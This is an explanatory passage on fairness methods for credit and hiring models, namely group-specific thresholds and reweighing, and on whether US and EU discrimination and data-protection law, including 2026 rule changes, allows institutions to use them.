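The model seems to favour the disadvantaged group among borrowers, but its disparate impact ratio among applicants is 0.70, which fails the four-fifths rule. Setting θ to 0.60 accepts the 300 disadvantaged applicants who scored 40% and closes the gap. The lender should choose θ on one half of the applications and check it on the other, where the margin of error for the difference is about 3.5 points.

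The results of reweighing also depend on which shares it uses. With shares taken from the borrowers, an ideal learner's thresholds are 50% for the advantaged group and 53% for the disadvantaged group, so the 15-point gap remains. Propensity weighting gives base rates of 55% and 40% among all applicants. With shares based on those rates, the thresholds are 53% and 38%, which produce the same decisions as θ = 0.60.

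Next, the lender estimates true positive rates. With θ = 0.60, the weighted rates are 73% for the advantaged group and 81% for the disadvantaged group, so parity leaves a gap in equal opportunity. But the 81% depends heavily on the 20 disadvantaged borrowers who scored 15%, each of whom has a weight of 50. About three of them repaid. If four had, the estimate would be 76%, and if two had, it would be 87%. The effective sample size for the group is 74. Capping the weights at 10 would make the estimate less variable but too high, at 96%, because it would leave out most of the creditworthy people whom the classifier refuses.

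Finally, the lender considers whether loan officers used information that isn't on file. Suppose applicants who would repay were 1.65 times as likely to be approved as applicants with the same file who would not. Then only 29% of applicants with a score of 40% would repay. Parity still holds, but about 86 of the 300 newly accepted applicants would repay instead of 120. Their repayments will show which figure is closer. The lender will learn nothing more about applicants who scored 15% unless it accepts some of them at random.

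## Does the law allow an institution to use these methods?

At θ = 0.60, the lender in the last example accepts disadvantaged applicants who scored 40% and refuses advantaged applicants with the same score. A refused applicant who obtained the rule could point to someone with the same score who was accepted only because of their group. The lender also has to know the group of everyone who scores between 40% and 60%. Reweighing needs the group only for the training records. If the finished model doesn't take group membership as an input, two applicants with the same features always get the same score.

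### Assumption A2

Kamiran and Calders adopted a design rule, assumption A2, that decisions should not use the sensitive attribute, partly because using it could create liability for reverse discrimination. A2 rules out the group-specific cut-offs in their own analysis of accuracy, so they changed the training data instead.

Kamiran and Calders's survey of discrimination law also shows why deleting the sensitive attribute may not be enough. Australia's Sex Discrimination Act 1984 covers less favourable treatment because of a characteristic that people of one sex generally have, so using a feature that stands in for sex can be unlawful too. They also call it "simply illegal" to use an ordinary classifier trained on discriminatory records. That claim is too strong, because legality depends largely on whether a given law covers unintended effects.

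In the 2018 paper, Kamiran and colleagues wrote that the law forbids the use of sensitive attributes in learning and prediction, yet their relabelling rule uses them. They defend this by arguing that nobody can control discrimination without knowing who belongs to which group, and that litigation and affirmative action require the same knowledge. This is a good argument for recording the attributes, but it doesn't show that individual decisions are allowed to depend on them.

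They also rate the "legal authenticity" of situational rejection as high and that of their other methods as medium. Situational rejection imitates a test that courts accept as evidence of discrimination. But the algorithm still uses an applicant's group to decide whom to compare the applicant with, so a man and a woman with identical files can get different decisions.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

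American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that disadvantages one group without sufficient justification. The law firm Parsons Behle & Latimer (2026) gives the example of a requirement that employees lift 100 pounds, which excludes more women than men and is unlawful unless the business needs it.

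The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and Congress wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991. An employer can therefore face a disparate impact claim if it leaves a gap between groups alone, and a disparate treatment claim if it uses group membership to close the gap. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates did better. The Court ruled that before taking such a step, an employer needs a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

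### The four-fifths rule as law

The 80% threshold comes from a California advisory committee on employment testing in the early 1970s. Four federal agencies adopted it in 1978 in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, as a rule of thumb for deciding which employers to examine. Under the Guidelines, a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant. The Guidelines cover employment, and the federal rules on equal credit contain no such threshold, so a lender that passes the test has no formal protection.

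An employer can be liable even when its final selection rates do not disadvantage a protected group. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white candidates. The Supreme Court held that this favourable final result did not excuse the test. By the same reasoning, an employer that uses a reject option classifier to equalise its final selection rates could still be liable for an earlier screening stage.

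### Federal policy at the end of 2026

Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The National Consumer Law Center describes the order as an instruction to remove the doctrine from guidance, regulation and enforcement. A president can't repeal a statute, so the order's effects differ between employment and credit.

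The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, decided to stop investigating disparate impact, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on law, concluded that the EEOC's reading of Title VII, including the Uniform Guidelines, is unconstitutional because employers could be liable for unequal results whatever their likely intent. The Office would keep disparate impact only as a way of uncovering intentional discrimination.

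Under this view, employers would only need to show that a practice reasonably serves a valid business purpose, according to CWC's *DOJ Opinion Letter Questions EEOC Disparate Impact Framework and Uniform Guidelines* (2026). Plaintiffs would also have to prove which practice caused the gap and identify an alternative that works equally well at comparable cost, according to the National Law Review. Both changes would make an ordinary hiring classifier much easier to defend.

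The opinion does not bind the courts, however. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) warns employers that they can still be liable under Title VII, since rejected applicants can sue even if the EEOC does nothing. The EEOC may soon rescind the Guidelines. By October 2026 it had sent a proposal to do so to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. In July, the EEOC (2026) also proposed to end employers' reports on the make-up of their workforce, which would leave less data for detecting gaps.

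Credit law has changed further. In 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, issued a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, that removes the "effects test", the credit version of disparate impact. The test had been in the regulation since 1977. The dispute is mainly about the wording of the Act, which prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" protected traits. The CFPB argues that the Act lacks language about effects, such as the phrase "otherwise adversely affect" in employment law, and that the committee reports behind the old rule are too weak to make up for this.

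Opponents replied that the Supreme Court used "on the basis of" in *Griggs* itself. They also pointed out that punitive damages under the Act depend partly on how intentional a violation was, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB answered that intent comes in degrees. Two federal appeals courts had accepted disparate-impact claims under the Act and two more had assumed they were possible, but the Supreme Court has never decided the question.

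The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that two advocacy groups and two analytics firms have sued to overturn it but did not ask the court to suspend it. The last brief is due on 12 January 2027. Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court upheld such claims in 2015, and some state laws allow them for other loans.

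### Are group-specific thresholds lawful?

For hiring, the most direct obstacle is a 1991 amendment to Title VII, which forbids employers to adjust scores or use "different cutoff scores" on employment-related tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If a court treats a classifier's score as the result of such a test, the reject option classifier does what the amendment prohibits.

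For credit scoring systems, the CFPB's official commentary allows age as a variable but no other protected trait. A lender may favour elderly applicants but may not count their age against them. The credit experiments described earlier treated customers under 25 as the disadvantaged group. With that grouping, a reject option classifier would raise the threshold for everyone older, including the elderly, which would count their age against them.

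Special purpose credit programmes, which can reserve loans for a group that would otherwise go without, used to be another option for lenders. The 2026 rule bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for them.

The best argument for group-specific thresholds is that applicants with the same score may not be equally likely to repay. In the trial-loan example, files were missing, so applicants in the disadvantaged group with a recorded score of 28.6% had a true repayment probability of 50%. A single cut-off would treat equally reliable borrowers differently. But the lender would need to prove that the records were wrong, and the prohibitions on using race or sex contain no exception for statistical corrections.

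Employers can also appeal to affirmative action. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed a county to promote a woman who had scored 73 in an interview over a man who had scored 75, which resembles a decision in the critical region. The ruling still stands, and J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes that the EEOC's withdrawal of its guidelines did not overturn it. But the county considered sex as one factor among several under a plan to correct a marked imbalance, whereas a reject option classifier decides every case in the critical region by group membership. The case also predates the 1991 ban on different cut-offs.

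Public bodies have even less freedom to use these methods, because the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection applies to them directly. In 2023 the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

### Does reweighing escape these objections?

Reweighing partly avoids the objections, but only if the developer removes the sensitive attribute from the model's inputs. If the attribute is included, reweighing amounts to setting a separate threshold for each group, so two people whose files differ only in sex can get different decisions, as they can under the reject option classifier.

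Reweighing has a better defence under Title VII if the model doesn't use the protected attribute as an input. The employer then applies one cut-off to everyone and doesn't alter anyone's score after the test. In *Ricci*, the Court said that employers may consider how to give people of every race a fair opportunity while they are designing a test. Choosing training weights is arguably part of designing the test.

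The counter-argument is that the weights still depend on group, and the employer chose them to change the outcome for each group. Lipton and colleagues showed that a model trained this way treats groups differently through correlated features. The CFPB's new commentary is a particular risk for lenders because it prohibits neutral criteria that serve as proxies for protected traits if the lender designed or applied them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people by those traits. The reweighing formula refers to the group explicitly, so a plaintiff could easily show that the lender had the group in mind.

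A lender with evidence that its labels are biased could argue that its aim was to predict repayment more accurately. That argument fails if the base rates really differ and the lender used reweighing only to equalise approvals. The new rule also weakens the defence that the lender was avoiding liability for disparate impact, because the CFPB no longer recognises that liability under the Act. The CFPB also lists, among the harms of the old effects test, that lenders considered protected traits when designing their policies.

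Outside mortgages, American lenders generally may not ask applicants about race or sex, so many estimate group membership from names and addresses. Several commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep using such estimates to check their compliance. Using the estimates to train a model goes further than checking compliance, and errors in them weaken the fairness correction.

### The European Union

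European law makes a similar distinction. Direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably because of a protected trait. Indirect discrimination means that an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Intent is irrelevant, and there is no four-fifths rule. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met a British condition for protection against unfair dismissal. The European Court of Justice thought this gap too small on its face, but added that a smaller gap could be evidence of discrimination if it persisted for years.

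The directives on race and sex discrimination extend to goods and services, including credit, while the one on age, disability, religion and sexual orientation covers only employment. A newer directive on consumer credit, due to apply from 20 November 2026, prohibits discrimination on more grounds, including age.

Group-specific thresholds look like direct discrimination, which an institution can justify only under narrow exceptions, such as the one for positive action in employment. In *Marschall* (1997), the Court allowed an employer to prefer a woman over an equally qualified man if it also considered his individual circumstances. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that gave posts to sufficiently qualified candidates of the under-represented sex even when others were better qualified. A reject option classifier that accepts a woman with a score of 40% and refuses a man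 with a score of 60% is much closer to the Swedish rule.

The Court has also been strict outside employment. Kamiran and Calders cite its 2011 ruling that insurers could no longer charge women less than men from 21 December 2012, even though men did, on average, have more accidents.

Data protection law imposes separate limits. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an institution may process special categories of data, including ethnicity, religion and health, only on specific grounds. Sex and age are not special categories, so the GDPR restricts reweighing by sex less than reweighing by ethnicity.

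As an exception, Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act of 2024 allows providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to process special categories of personal data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be sufficient. They must also restrict access to the data, keep them from third parties, and delete them once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. In its proposal for the Digital Omnibus, the law amending the Act, the European Commission sought to extend this permission to deployers, the institutions that use AI systems, and to systems that are not high-risk.

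This exception suits reweighing, which needs the attribute only for a limited time. The reject option classifier needs it from each new applicant for as long as the system runs, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to delete it. The GDPR also allows fully automated decisions based on special categories of data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. A lender could therefore be allowed to use ethnicity to test for bias but not to make the decision.

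The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The discrimination directives and the GDPR apply in the meantime.

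### Ratios from censored records

The Uniform Guidelines define the selection rate as the share of applicants or candidates whom the employer selects. The earlier lender's new model had a selection-rate ratio of 1 among past borrowers but 0.5 among all applicants. Only the second ratio fits the Guidelines' definition, so the lender could not use the first as a defence.

Censored records can also make it look as if there is a violation when there is none, as they did when the same lender used a single cut-off of 60%. A lender that responded with group-specific thresholds would treat people differently by group without a real gap to justify it. Under *Ricci*, an employer that did the same would struggle to show a strong basis in evidence.

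Some rules already require institutions to look beyond past customers. Article 10 of the AI Act requires the training and test data for high-risk systems to be sufficiently representative and to have suitable statistical properties for the people the institution will use the system on, who for a credit model are applicants. The CFPB's commentary requires lenders to revalidate their scoring systems regularly, and suggests checking whether recent applications differ from the population used for validation. That check is about accuracy, but a lender could use the same applications to calculate selection rates for everyone who applied.

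Even a complete file of applications leaves out people who never applied. Suppose an employer hires 20 of 100 male applicants and 10 of 50 female applicants, but its reputation deterred another 50 equally qualified women. The ratio of the women's hiring rate to the men's is 1. If all 100 women had applied and the employer had still hired 10, the ratio would have been 0.5. The Guidelines let agencies treat a smaller gap in hiring rates as adverse impact when an employer's actions have discouraged one group from applying.
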